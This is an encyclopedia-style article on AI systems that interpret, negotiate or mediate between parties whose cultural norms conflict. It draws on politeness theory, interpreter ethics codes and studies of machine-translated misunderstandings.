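# AI intermediaries between parties with conflicting cultural norms

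## What an AI intermediary is and how cultural norms conflict

An AI intermediary is an artificial intelligence system through which two parties communicate or deal with each other. Most run on a large language model, a program that learned to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. The parties may come from cultures that disagree about how to be polite, who should be told what, and which words or gestures create a duty. Sometimes the intermediary has to act even though none of its options would satisfy both parties.

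Such a system can take one of three roles. An interpreter carries messages between the parties. For example, a tenant describes a leaking pipe to a phone in Vietnamese, and the landlord hears the complaint in English. A delegate bargains for one party, as when a small importer lets a program agree a price and delivery date with a factory abroad. The importer is then the program's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A mediator helps both parties settle a dispute, such as one between a buyer and a seller in different countries over a parcel with the wrong item in it.

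People call what happens in both of the last two cases "negotiation", but *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of online disputes between people from over 75 countries, separates deal-making from dispute resolution. Parties to a deal hope to gain something and can go to someone else if the talks fail, while parties to a dispute already have a relationship that has gone wrong. Disputes are more emotional, and anger, which tends to win concessions in a deal, tends to make a dispute worse. A mediator always works on a dispute, whereas a delegate mostly makes deals but may also represent one side of a dispute. The two roles therefore differ ultimately in whom the system serves.

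Interpreting is the role most people encounter in late 2026, because phones, earbuds and video-call software translate speech as it happens. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports growing use of language models in customer service, coaching and mental-health support. A customer-service system that answers complaints for a company is a delegate in the sense used here. Mediation is at an earlier stage. In 2025, the uses Hale and colleagues envisioned for their data included systems that monitor human disputes and step in.

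### Norms that differ and norms that conflict

A social norm is a group's rule about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms in nearly the same way, with examples ranging from the ban on theft to how close to stand to someone while talking. Norms don't need to be written down, because social pressure keeps them in place. People who have adopted a norm follow it and judge others by it, often so automatically that they hardly notice. They are therefore likely to take a breach as rudeness or bad faith before it occurs to them that the other side has a different rule.

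Most differences between norms do no harm. Two parties' norms differ whenever they allow different sets of actions in a given situation. They conflict only when no action is acceptable under both, so that whatever one side requires, the other forbids or takes to mean something else.

*Politeness* (2014), by the linguists Leech and Larina, gives examples on both sides of this line. In Russian, a plain imperative with "please" is a courteous request in many settings, even to a stranger, where an English speaker would prefer "Could you help me?". But Russian also has the indirect form, mostly for formal occasions, so an intermediary can use it at a business meeting without offending anyone. Invitations are harder. An English host who adds "please don't worry if you have other plans" is being considerate, but to a Russian speaker the same sentence can sound insincere, even offensive, because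 a host who wanted the guest to come would insist. A host inviting both English and Russian speakers may therefore be unable to find one sentence that suits them all.

That is a conflict over politeness, and an interpreter can often ease it by giving each side a different rendering, meaning the version of a message that the receiving party gets. The Russian guest hears an insistent invitation, the English guest hears one that is easy to decline, and both understand what the host meant. Human interpreters already adjust tone often. Wang, in *Interpreting Impoliteness in the Context of AI*, had 18 freelance interpreters put a hostile speech by the British politician Nigel Farage into Chinese. They softened 61.1% of the rude passages and sharpened 0.6%. Farage meant to be rude, so these were not cultural misunderstandings, and under their own code of ethics interpreters should not alter a message.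 Still, the experiment suggests that interpreters usually change the tone of what they translate.

Conflicts over disclosure are about who should hear what, from whom and when. Suppose a daughter asks the hospital not to tell her father that he has cancer, but the doctors believe a patient must know. An interpreter can make the news gentler, but after the consultation the father will still either know or not know. If the interpreter makes the news so vague that he doesn't understand it, the interpreter has decided the matter in the daughter's favour while presenting that decision as translation.

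Conflicts over obligation have the same structure. Suppose a supplier says yes to a delivery date out of courtesy, and the buyer takes the yes for a promise and books a ship. An intermediary could word the yes differently for each company to match its expectations, and both could be satisfied until the ship arrived. But the supplier either owes the delivery or does not, and as with disclosure, different wording cannot make that fact different for each party.

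In practice the kinds overlap. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the Persian custom of *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals in which the polite answer is often the opposite of the direct one. A taxi driver who refuses the fare is being polite. If a translation app renders the driver's words literally and the passenger leaves without paying, a misunderstanding about manners has led to an unpaid debt.

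### Face and the weight of an act

Much research on politeness starts from the idea of face, the public self-image a person wants others to respect. The idea seems to come from China, as Wang notes, but the commonly used version comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published their theory in 1978 and revised it in 1987. They divide face into negative face, the wish to act without interference, and positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of.

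A face-threatening act is an utterance that puts either want at risk. A request presses on the hearer's negative face, since it asks for time or effort, while criticism hurts the positive kind. An apology or a confession threatens the speaker's own face. Speakers respond with mitigation, wording that softens the act. Brown and Levinson arrange the options in order: say it bluntly, soften it with friendliness, soften it with deference, hint, or keep quiet. The heavier the act, the further along this list they expect a speaker to go, and they give a formula for the weight:

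W(x) = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R(x)

W(x) is the weight of the act x. D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the ranking of the imposition, or how much the act intrudes on someone in that culture and situation.

Suppose each term in the formula runs from 1 to 5, a scale chosen only for this example. An engineer has to tell a client's director, whom she has met twice, that a delivery will be two weeks late. The standards she grew up with put the distance at 3, the director's power over her at 2 and the imposition at 2, for a total of 7. The director's standards also put the distance at 3, but they put power and imposition at 4 each, for a total of 11. She softens the news enough for a 7, and the director thinks her brusque. Half of the four-point gap comes from rank and half from how serious a delay is. An interpreter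 with this information would add deference and an apology but keep the date clear, because the director needs it.

Nobody measures these things in points, and a simple sum assumes that distance matters as much between equals as between a clerk and a minister. It also ignores the risk of being too polite. Leech and Larina point out that "Could I possibly interrupt?", said to one's own family, can come across as cold sarcasm. An intermediary that adds extra softening to be safe may therefore cause the offence it was meant to prevent.

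A more basic objection is that the theory generalises Western assumptions. Critics such as Ide, Matsumoto and Wierzbicka, whose case Leech and Larina summarise, find this bias in its concept of face, its stress on threats, and its picture of speakers as separate individuals of equal standing. They argue that many Eastern societies put the group and its ranks first. The Russian invitation supports their objection. On Brown and Levinson's account, the polite host protects the guest's negative face by leaving a way out, but in the Russian case the way out causes offence. The theory also fits compliments badly, because it treats warmth as a repair for some threat, and a compliment can raise a person's face when there is no threat to repair.

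Leech and Larina accept this only in part. English also has insistent invitations ("I won't take 'no' for an answer!"), as does Chinese, so the cultures differ in degree. Brown and Levinson themselves wrote that their principles apply differently across cultures and across groups within a culture. If cultures had no pattern in common, it would make no sense to use the word "politeness" for more than one of them. Their view seems about right. It is still useful to ask how much distance, power and imposition a message involves, but the answers have to come from evidence about the people concerned, and so does any rule that leaving room to refuse is the courteous choice.

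The bias matters for machines because it can affect the measures used to evaluate them. In an experiment on *taarof* that van Duijn and colleagues report, a standard politeness measure rated 84.5% of a language model's answers as polite, but only 41.7% were correct under the custom.

### High and low context

Besides face, cultures differ in how much of a message they put into words. The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall introduced the distinction between high-context and low-context communication in 1976, and *From Class to Culture* (Oliver, 2016) traces its history. In high-context communication, as Hall defined it, listeners get most of the message from the setting and from what they already know. In low-context communication, nearly all of the message is in the words. Hall placed Japanese, Chinese and American Indian cultures towards the high end and American, German and Scandinavian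 ones towards the low end. A high-context speaker with something on his mind expects others to know what it is, so he does not state it explicitly.

This puts the high-context party at a disadvantage when the intermediary works from text, because more of that party's meaning is lost than the low-context party's. For example, a buyer might sit in silence at dinner when the seller names a price, and write the next day, "We will think about your proposal." The silence was the buyer's answer, but it isn't in the email. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that language models cannot see or hear what a human participant does, and in most cases have no knowledge of earlier exchanges. Memory and cameras may reduce this disadvantage, but there is little evidence so far on how much they help.

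Hall applied the terms both to single messages and to whole cultures, and the first use holds up better. His own examples include Japanese speakers who switch to a pointedly explicit manner. The British sociologist Basil Bernstein had described almost the same contrast years earlier as "restricted" and "elaborated" code, and explained it by social structure, above all class. Bernstein thought that everyone can use restricted code, the compressed way of speaking, and that it flourishes wherever people share assumptions, such as in an army unit or a group of teenagers. English speakers at an office use it when one asks whether Sarah is a good colleague, another replies that she is always on time, and everyone present understands the implied criticism.

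### Dignity, face and honor cultures

The psychologists Leung and Cohen, in *Within- and between-culture variation* (2011), sort cultures by where a person's worth comes from. In a dignity culture, everyone is born with equal worth, and neither their own actions nor other people's can easily take it away. *Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”* gives North America and Northwest Europe as examples and says people there expect the law to protect them and punish offenders.

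In an honor culture a person has to claim worth and defend it. *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* lists Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia, and traces the pattern to places where wealth was easy to carry off and the law was weak or absent, so that a reputation for hitting back was worth having. In a face culture, typically in East Asia, worth also depends on others, but retaliation costs the injured person still more of it. (The word is confusing here. In Brown and Levinson's sense everybody has face, in every culture.)

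The scheme predicts different reactions to the same insult. According to Hale and colleagues, someone from a dignity culture might shrug or even smile, someone from an honor culture might react with intense anger, especially if the insult involves their family, and someone from a face culture might stop showing any emotion. A mediator that took silence for calm would misread the person from the face culture, and one that took anger for a refusal to settle would misread the person from the honor culture. The evidence is uneven because psychologists have mostly compared Western with East Asian societies and have studied honor cultures much less.

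### What a country average says about one person

The main criticism of all these schemes is that a country's average is weak evidence about an individual. Oliver finds that Hall usually meant a nation when he wrote "culture", and left out differences of class, region, ethnicity and gender. A commentator on a 1968 article by Hall had already asked for "fewer undifferentiated 'Americans,' 'Arabs,' and 'Greeks.'"

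Nationality can be a weak guide to a person's norms. In an invented example, people in two countries rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that one must defend one's honor. The averages are 4.0 and 4.8, and answers in both countries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. A reasonably large survey would reliably detect this difference. But if an intermediary took one random person from each country and predicted from nationality which of them held the belief more strongly, it would be wrong about 32% of the time.

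Leung and Cohen's theory accounts for this by treating individuals as free to endorse or reject their culture's ideals. They also argue that the same trait means different things in different cultures. In their two experiments, the type of person who was most helpful and honest in one culture was the least likely to be so in another. Adding a correction for personality to a correction for country would therefore not work either. Hale and colleagues took more care, asking each participant 18 questions about dignity, face and honor so that they had a measurement of the person as well as a country.

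An intermediary can rarely hand out a questionnaire, but it should still take culture into account. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models trained mostly on English text default to direct, English-speaking manners when nothing tells them otherwise. A system with no assumptions about nationality therefore still has cultural assumptions. The intermediary can make better guesses from the schemes, for example that a silence may be a refusal or that a yes may be a courtesy, but it has to find out from the person whether the guess is right.

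## Deciding whom the agent serves and what role it may take

When a buyer is silent after an offer, an intermediary can translate only the words, ask the buyer what the silence meant, tell the seller that the silence may have been an answer, or urge the seller to lower the price. Which of these it may do depends on whom it works for and what role the parties have accepted. Human interpreters have argued over the same question for decades, and their professional bodies have put answers in writing.

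### What court and hospital codes require

The strictest rules come from the courts. In 1995 the National Center for State Courts in the United States published the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* for states to adopt, and South Dakota's *Interpreter Code of Ethics* repeats its preamble almost word for word. The first canon of the Model Code requires a complete and accurate rendering, with nothing altered, omitted or added, "and without explanation". Interpreters must include obscenities, rambling and apparent slips of the tongue. If a phrase has no equivalent, or only the interpreter can see a misunderstanding, the interpreter must ask the court's permission to explain.

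Under the Model Code, interpreters should convey meaning and register and avoid literal renderings that distort them, though judges often ask for word-for-word translation. *Evolving Views of the Court Interpreter's Role* (Mikkelson, 2008) cites a case in which a word in an African language literally meant "arrow" but in context meant "gun". The interpreter mistranslated it, and the court wrongly acquitted the defendant.

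The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US professional body, published *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* in 2004. Its drafters compared ten earlier codes, held focus groups in nine places and collected 500 survey replies. Under the code, interpreters should convey the "content and spirit" of a message in its cultural context. The commentary does not allow them to adapt the message, and they have to convey everything the way the speaker said it. They may not clean up an offensive remark, partly because such language can be a symptom the doctor needs to hear. The softening that Wang measured would break this code as well as the court one.

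The two codes differ on explanation. NCIHC obliges interpreters to alert the parties to possible cultural barriers. It also lets interpreters share cultural information, for instance when beliefs clash or a word has no equivalent, provided that all parties explicitly consent. If a speaker is about to give offence by accident, the interpreter may say so, remind the speaker that every remark will be interpreted, and offer a chance to rephrase. This leaves the choice with the speaker, and it would also suit software well, because a text-based intermediary can show the warning before the message is sent.

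They differ even more over advocacy, which means acting on one person's behalf. The Model Code forbids any service except interpreting and translating. NCIHC allows advocacy when a patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk and milder steps have failed. Its committee left the principle out of the first draft but added it after working interpreters asked for guidance. The principle remains controversial, but NCIHC's *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* keeps it as one of eleven.

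Most of this disagreement comes from differences in setting. In a trial, a lawyer may be trying to catch a witness in an inconsistency, and a helpful sentence from the interpreter would become part of the testimony. In a clinic, both sides want the patient to get better. Mikkelson applies this distinction to individual conversations. The same court interpreter might suggest a question during a private meeting between lawyer and client, then stay close to the original wording when that client testifies.

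A general translation app usually can't tell which kind of conversation it is translating, and behavior that helps in one kind can do harm in another. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), which draws lessons for software from human interpreting, says a good interpreter silently corrects a number that the speaker plainly got wrong, as long as this causes no embarrassment. Doing this in court would breach the first canon.

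### From conduit to advocate

Interpreters often describe their work as a range of four roles, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Role | What it permits | When an interpreter may take it up | How the parties learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Rendering everything, including tone | From the start, and again after every interruption | An opening statement that everything said will go across |
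| Clarifier | Asking a speaker to repeat or explain; pointing out that the parties are talking about different things | When the interpreter did not hear or understand, or the parties have not noticed the mix-up | The interpreter speaks as "the interpreter" and tells the other party what was asked |
| Cultural broker | Raising the possibility that a cultural difference is blocking understanding | When the parties have not spotted the difference themselves | The same notice to both, worded as a possibility |
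| Advocate | Speaking for one party and trying to persuade the other | When serious harm is imminent and milder steps have failed, in settings that allow it | The interpreter says that this is no longer interpreting and keeps both parties informed |

In *Interpreter Advocacy in Healthcare Encounters*, a paper for NCIHC, Kontrimas, Langan and colleagues (2021) prefer to speak of one role with several interventions instead of these four separate roles, because the older wording led people to think that interpreters who advocate have stepped outside their job. They also limit advocacy to cases where the interpreter both speaks for someone and tries to persuade a person with authority, so asking for clarification or raising a cultural difference doesn't count.

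Their example shows how quickly an interpreter may have to move from giving information to advocating. A nurse is about to inflate a blood-pressure cuff on an arm that contains a port, an implanted access point for treatment. The interpreter, who remembers the port from an earlier visit, says that there may be one in that arm. This is information that anyone present can check. If the nurse starts pumping anyway, the interpreter says "Stop", which is advocacy. Where time allows, interpreters should first ask whether the information is verifiable, whether someone else is likely to notice the danger, and whether the patient would rather speak. Once someone has dealt with the risk, the interpreter goes back to interpreting.

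The codes also differ on how much a cultural broker may say. Kontrimas and colleagues let the interpreter offer cultural information as a hypothesis. *Ethics and Standards for The Community Interpreter*, by García-Beyaert, Bancroft and colleagues, is stricter. The interpreter may point out that a cultural difference seems to be hindering communication, but must leave the explanation to the people concerned. The only exception is when they seem unable to resolve a misunderstanding that threatens someone's health or safety.

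In one of their examples, a patient refuses critical blood tests. The interpreter first tells the doctor and patient that they may have different ideas about what happens when blood is drawn. If the doctor does not ask about this, the interpreter then adds that the patient may fear fatal consequences. The principle behind this approach is communicative autonomy, each party's capacity to be responsible for and in control of their own communication. CCHI (2025), a US body that certifies healthcare interpreters, names communicative autonomy as an example of an ethical decision-making framework.

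The stricter rule looks like the better default for AI. An explanation that begins "people from her culture" presents a group average as knowledge about her. Asking her takes one more turn and gets an answer from the only person who knows. But the rule depends on the other party taking the hint, and a hurried doctor may not.

Hernandez-Iverson's *IMIA Guide on Medical Interpreter Ethical Conduct* (2010), written for the International Medical Interpreters Association, sets another limit by telling interpreters to intervene when the parties misunderstand each other but not when they merely disagree. The guide avoids the word "broker" because it suggests a negotiator.

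A case in the same guide shows how hard it is to follow such rules. After a miscarriage, a woman told her doctor that she didn't want to be here anymore, and the doctor promised to get her out of the clinic soon. Her tone worried the interpreter, who told the doctor outside the room that the woman might mean she would rather not be alive. She turned out to be severely depressed, and the hospital admitted her. The interpreter may have saved her life, but did so without her knowledge, and the guide says each party has a right to know what the other is saying. The interpreter could have asked her in front of the doctor what she meant by "here", which would probably have alerted the doctor without the secrecy.

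### The case for the conduit and the evidence against it

The conduit rule protects evidence. A jury has to judge what a witness said, and an interpreter who tidies up a confused answer makes the witness look more reliable than the original words would. The rule also sets a fair level of help. The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* aims to let a non-English speaker understand as much as an English speaker of the same education and intelligence. An English-speaking defendant gets no private commentary on courtroom customs, so on this view a defendant who doesn't speak English shouldn't get it either.

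Above all, the rule against deliberate changes limits the interpreter's power. As NCIHC observes, the interpreter is usually the only person in the room who understands both sides, so neither side can check the work. A promise to change nothing on purpose can be tested later against a recording, which makes it much easier to enforce than a promise to make only beneficial changes.

Mikkelson recounts a dispute about how far beyond this an interpreter might go. In 1996 Robert Barsky proposed that interpreters in refugee hearings become recognised intermediaries who could improve a claimant's story and make up for the claimant's misjudgments. Sabine Fenton replied in 2001 that people would then see the interpreter as one of the decision-makers. The interpreters she surveyed wanted to be as invisible as possible. Barsky was responding to a real imbalance, since a frightened claimant faces officials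 who know the procedure. But a claimant whose interpreter has rewritten the story can no longer vouch for it under questioning. A lawyer is better placed to correct the imbalance, and can do so openly.

The main case against the conduit role comes from studies of what interpreters do. Cecilia Wadensjö described interpreted talk as a conversation among three people, and Cynthia Roy found that interpreters help manage whose turn it is to speak. Claudia Angelelli surveyed conference, court, medical and telephone interpreters in three countries. They saw themselves as visible in every setting, and reported building trust, explaining cultural gaps and siding with one of the parties. Bente Jacobsen found that even interpreters in Danish courts were ready to add material to convey what they thought the speaker meant. Almommani, in *Navigating the Gray Zone* (2024), adds that interpreters may unknowingly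 soften a lower-ranking speaker's words to a superior.

These findings refute the idea that an interpreter acting as a conduit has no influence, but they don't show that interpreters should use more of it. Angelelli's survey, for instance, records what interpreters think they do, and reporting that some side with one party is not a reason to do so. The conduit rule still holds as a limit on deliberate changes, even though interpreters were never neutral channels.

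Even in conduit mode, an intermediary translating the English word "you" into German has to choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie* without instruction from the speaker. A setting labelled "exact translation" therefore overstates what any system can do, and the designer has to decide how the system fills such gaps.

### One job or two

If interpreting and cultural explanation conflict, one solution is to give them to different people. Martín and Phelan argue for this in *Interpreters and Cultural Mediators*, drawing on their work in Irish healthcare. Their cultural mediator tells patients what they are entitled to, helps doctors understand patients' customs, meets each side alone, assesses the situation and proposes a plan. The job includes calming conflicts, but it is different from the dispute mediation discussed so far. An interpreter who did these things would have opinions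 about the case and private knowledge from both sides, and could hardly be impartial afterwards.

Under one proposal, a cultural mediator first helps the two sides get on and then leaves, and an interpreter handles the language from there. Patients may decline the mediator, but anyone without fluent English should always have an interpreter.

Their best argument is that the two needs often occur separately. Many Nigerians in Ireland speak perfect English but may know nothing of the Irish health system, and Spain has long provided cultural mediators for Roma patients whose mother tongue is Spanish. They also doubt that speaking a patient's language gives an interpreter the necessary cultural knowledge. An interpreter from France may work for a patient from Burkina Faso or Cameroon, but has no special insight into either country.

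Unlike Martín and Phelan, the NCIHC considers cultural brokering part of ordinary interpreting. A strict division of labour also raises a practical worry. Martín and Phelan report that Irish health services made very little use of cultural mediators, and when only an interpreter is present, nobody is responsible for the cultural problem. Their essay rests on professional experience and does not compare patients served by one person with patients served by two.

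AI changes this debate because adding a second role takes almost no extra effort. A single product could act as a cultural adviser before a meeting and as an interpreter during it. Students in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) wanted a similar AI that could switch between roles such as adviser, translator and challenger, but they doubted its neutrality.

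Their doubt is reasonable, since cost was not the main problem Martín and Phelan identified. An interpreter that can draw on fears a patient shared privately with the adviser is no longer impartial. In software, the important separation is therefore between the two roles' memories. The interpreting session should start without notes from the advisory session unless the person who confided agrees to share them.

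Martín and Phelan want human cultural mediators to make their own services redundant, and this aim carries over to AI. *AI as Relational Translator* (2026) sketches an AI system that would help migrants with cultural difficulties, restore direct contact between people and gradually reduce its own part in that contact. A company that earns money by the minute has little reason to design a system that people will need less over time.

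### Serving both parties, one party or the institution that pays

Suppose the tenant with the leaking pipe opens a translation app before the landlord joins the call, and mentions that her sister has moved in without permission. How the app should handle this information depends on who its principals are.

An agent that serves both parties owes them an accurate exchange, but not a good outcome. The interpreting scholar Daniel Gile called this "rotating side-taking", because the interpreter speaks for whoever is talking. Confidentiality protects the conversation from outsiders, but nothing said during it can be kept secret from the other party. NCIHC therefore wants interpreters to warn patients in advance not to say anything in front of the doctor that they want to hide. An app can do better by not listening until both people are there. If someone makes the remark about the sister before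 then, it is not part of the conversation, and the app should not relay it unprompted.

Healthcare codes give a patient's secret less protection when keeping it is dangerous. In an example from García-Beyaert and colleagues, a patient tells the interpreter about a sexually transmitted infection and asks him to hide it from the doctor. The interpreter tells the doctor because the treatment depends on it. NCIHC would have him first encourage the patient to tell the doctor directly. Neither rule supports disclosure to a landlord, whose interest in the sister has nothing to do with keeping the tenant safe.

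An agent that serves two principals also has to be impartial about manners. If the app makes the tenant's complaint more deferential to suit the landlord's expectations, it has to be equally ready to adjust the landlord's reply to suit hers.

If the app is the tenant's delegate, it does not tell the landlord about the sister, just as the importer's program would conceal the highest price the importer will pay. It has no duty to be impartial toward the landlord, but it should not lie about the sister, and the landlord needs to know that it works for the tenant.

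The court code excludes interpreters who have a financial interest in the case or whose pay depends on the result. But a delegate is designed to pursue one party's interest. If the tenant's delegate is also the only translator, the landlord depends on it for the meaning of every sentence. The landlord should at least be free to run a separate translation.

Often, though, an institution supplies the system, and here it might be the company that manages the building. Human interpreters work under two models. Court interpreters owe their duty to the court and the public, even when one of the parties pays them. In hospitals, NCIHC lets information circulate within the treating team and gives staff interpreters more freedom to disclose it inside the institution. If the management company copied the hospital model, information about the sister would end up in its files. The hospital rule is defensible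 because the treating team exists for the patient's benefit. A company that collects rent doesn't exist for its tenants' benefit, so the court model fits it better.

A mediator's loyalty can also depend on who pays them, even when no rule requires it. Martín and Phelan observe that cultural mediators hired by a community organisation may feel compelled to defend the patient, while those employed by the health service may feel they have to justify its decisions. A payer can influence software more directly, by writing its instructions.

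A few lines of instructions can change an AI interpreter's role. One set of instructions tested in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) encourages the interpreter to translate liberally, adapt honorifics until they feel native to the recipient, and spell out implicit cultural context where it is critical. An interpreter that does this is no longer a conduit, and a court would forbid it. The people talking through such a system would not normally see the instructions. Similarly, if a retailer tells a system labelled "interpreter" to keep refunds low, the system is acting as the retailer's delegate.

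### What the codes assume about the interpreter

The codes are written for people, and some of their safeguards, such as accountability, depend on that. According to Hernandez-Iverson, an interpreter who breaks the IMIA code can face an ethics committee and lose certification, but a program has no career that such penalties could harm. One student in the co-design study linked AI's limited authority to its inability to take responsibility for its suggestions. An organisation has to take that responsibility instead, and the parties need to know which one and how to reach it. Some companies that supply remote human interpreters already appoint a contact through whom interpreters can raise serious concerns with the hospital. An AI service could do the same.

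The codes also assume that the interpreter is in the room, or nearly so. Kontrimas and colleagues report that telephone interpreters miss the body language that would reveal distress, often don't know the purpose of the visit, and find it harder to tell who has the authority to fix a problem. Doctors start most of the calls and can end them with a click. In a 2019 study, Spanish-speaking patients often called the service "la maquina", the machine, even though a person was speaking.

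An AI intermediary usually has the same handicaps. Advocacy needs stronger grounds than any other intervention, and for now an AI has weaker grounds than an interpreter in the room for deciding that someone is in danger.

A third assumption is that the interpreter can decline. Under the codes, interpreters should turn down work beyond their skill and declare conflicts of interest, and court interpreters must also report anyone who pressures them to break the rules. Even human interpreters find it hard to decline. Martín and Phelan describe Polish interpreters in Ireland who reluctantly agreed to work for Slovak patients because they feared the patients would otherwise have no interpreter at all. But a translation app starts whenever someone opens it. *Toward Machine Interpreting* notes that human interpreters can ask questions, add short explanations or refuse to work in bad acoustic conditions,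 while the speech translation systems of 2025 could take very few such actions.

*Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) proposes that designers build systems that detect signs of trouble, such as noise or incoherent speech, and then decide whether to proceed, hedge, omit something or ask for clarification. This mostly matches what interpreters do, but García-Beyaert and colleagues accept summaries and omissions only when nothing else is possible and the interpreter tells the parties. Systems should also disclose what they omit, because the parties can't trust a conduit that drops sentences without telling them.

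Refusal is the hardest of these actions to reproduce. A designer can program the system to stop when it encounters a language it handles badly. But the designer's company profits when the system continues, and no colleague or professional body supports the system's decision to stop. The stopping rules therefore have to be fixed before launch, in a form that outsiders can inspect.

NCIHC expects a code of ethics to guide how interpreters use the power that comes from understanding both sides. This concern applies even more strongly to an AI intermediary, which has that power in thousands of conversations at once, so a poor default affects them all. However, an AI intermediary can keep an exact record of the original and the rendering, which a human interpreter working from memory cannot.

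### Fixing and announcing the role

Most of these choices have to be made before the first message, because even asking for permission to explain a cultural difference reveals that the intermediary thinks there is one. The designer or the organisation that deploys the system can settle the role in six steps.

1. **List the principals.** Ask who can change the system's instructions, who can read its records and who gains from the result. Anyone on that list who is not a principal is a conflict of interest, and both parties should hear about it.

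2. **Classify the conversation.** Mikkelson suggests asking whether the parties are collaborating or opposing each other, what the exchange is for, and whether they would misunderstand each other even in a shared language. If they are opponents, or the exact words may serve as evidence, limit an interpreter to conduit and clarifier. If they share a goal, it may also point out possible cultural differences.

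3. **Set the furthest step.** An AI interpreter should not advocate. When it has checkable information about a danger, it should give that information to both parties and call a named person who can act on it.

4. **Write the stopping rules.** They should cover languages the system handles badly, sound too poor to work with, and any instruction that contradicts the role it has announced.

5. **Tell each party, in their own language, before they meet.** For a clinic the notice might read: "This is an automated interpreter supplied by the clinic. It passes on everything you both say. If a cultural difference may be causing a misunderstanding, it will tell you both. The clinic keeps a record. You can have a human interpreter instead." Each person should answer separately, because turning down the doctor's app to the doctor's face is itself a face-threatening act, and some patients will agree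 just to avoid it.

6. **Announce every change.** When the intermediary speaks for itself, it says so and gives both parties the same message. If it needs a different role altogether, such as moving from interpreter to mediator, it stops and asks both of them again.

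## Telling a difference in norms from an error or a real disagreement

An American manager asks a colleague in Tokyo whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. The translation software shows the reply as "It is possible", but at five there is no report. The software may have mistranslated the reply, for instance by turning a question about a later time into a statement. The colleague may have been declining politely, and the two have different norms for saying no. Or they may have understood each other and disagreed, because the colleague thought another job was more urgent.

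Before it acts, an intermediary has to work out whether a problem comes from a mistranslation, a difference in norms, or a real disagreement, because the remedies differ. It should correct a mistranslation, and it can point out a difference in norms if its role allows that. An interpreter should leave a disagreement to the parties.

### Cues, and what a wrong diagnosis costs

A translation error can show up in the text as a reply that doesn't fit the question, a number that changes between turns, or a different meaning from a second translation system. An intermediary should check for these signs first, because it can do so without troubling anyone and because translation and technical problems often cause misunderstandings. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 video calls between pairs of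 people who spoke different languages and relied on live machine translation. Two annotators logged 222 misunderstandings and attributed 36.5% to translation errors and about a third to delays and technical faults. The other 29.7% could have happened in a single language, and the annotators did not separate cultural causes from the rest. Most participants came from the researchers' own circles, so the shares may be different between strangers.

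When norms differ, the words can be accurate and one side can still mistake what the other means by them, for example by taking a refusal as an invitation to keep negotiating. Complaints about character are also a sign of a difference in norms. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) notes that people tend to explain an unclear message by the speaker's personality and overlook the situation. So when a manager calls a colleague "evasive", the intermediary should recheck what the colleague said.

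Abbaschian defines a disagreement as a case where the listener understands the message correctly and then rejects it. The intermediary can test for this by having each side restate the other's position. If the manager says "You put the client's order first" and the colleague confirms it, they disagree about priorities, and a better translation won't help. Some norm conflicts are also disagreements in this sense. The daughter and the doctors who disagree about telling her father his diagnosis may fully understand each other's customs.

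The line between a translation error and a difference in norms is blurred. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) lists "literalization" among the errors of translation systems, meaning a word-by-word rendering that loses the conventional sense. The phrase "It is possible" may be an example. The linguist Jenny Thomas, whose distinction Abbaschian uses, separated communication failures that come from how a language conventionally expresses an act from those that come from different views of what is socially appropriate. A better rendering can fix the first kind but not the second, because the parties would still judge the act itself differently.

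Each wrong diagnosis causes a different problem. If the intermediary mistakes a difference in norms for a translation error, it translates the sentence again, gets the same words and finds nothing wrong. If it mistakes a translation error for a difference in norms, the error goes uncorrected and the manager learns something false about Japanese people. If it mistakes a difference in norms for a disagreement, the manager may reprimand the colleague for breaking a promise the colleague didn't think they had made. Mistaking a disagreement for a difference in norms is probably the worst error. If a buyer is told that a supplier's refusal is only a customary opening, the buyer will keep pressing even though the supplier meant it.

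Silence is weak evidence that people understand each other. In the calls that Čechovič and colleagues studied, the speakers showed no awareness of 43% of the misunderstandings. Abbaschian points out that admitting a misunderstanding can mean losing face, and cites an experiment in which people asked for clarification less often when they knew that a machine had produced the words. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, recommend that translation tools help people repair a breakdown in communication together.

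### What language models can detect

Čechovič and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, search the transcripts for misunderstandings. According to their table, the model and the annotators agreed on 122 cases, the annotators alone found 137, and the annotators rejected 36 of the model's suggestions. On those counts, 77% of the model's flags were correct, but it found only 47% of the misunderstandings. The paper reports these two percentages the other way round.

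Ideally, an intermediary would predict misunderstandings. Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Reading between the Lines*, tested whether a model could tell what readers from another culture would find hard. They showed 57 English-language book reviews from Goodreads to 50 people in India, Mexico and the United States, who marked whatever they did not understand. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the marked passages into cultural and other difficulties, and two people checked a sample of the classifications. Readers in India often marked "Al Gore", while those in Mexico and the United States marked "topper from engineering institute".

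At least one reader had a cultural difficulty with 83% of the reviews. That figure is probably too high for reviews in general, because the researchers chose texts in which another model had already found an unfamiliar cultural item. Readers had a cultural difficulty in 33% of individual readings.

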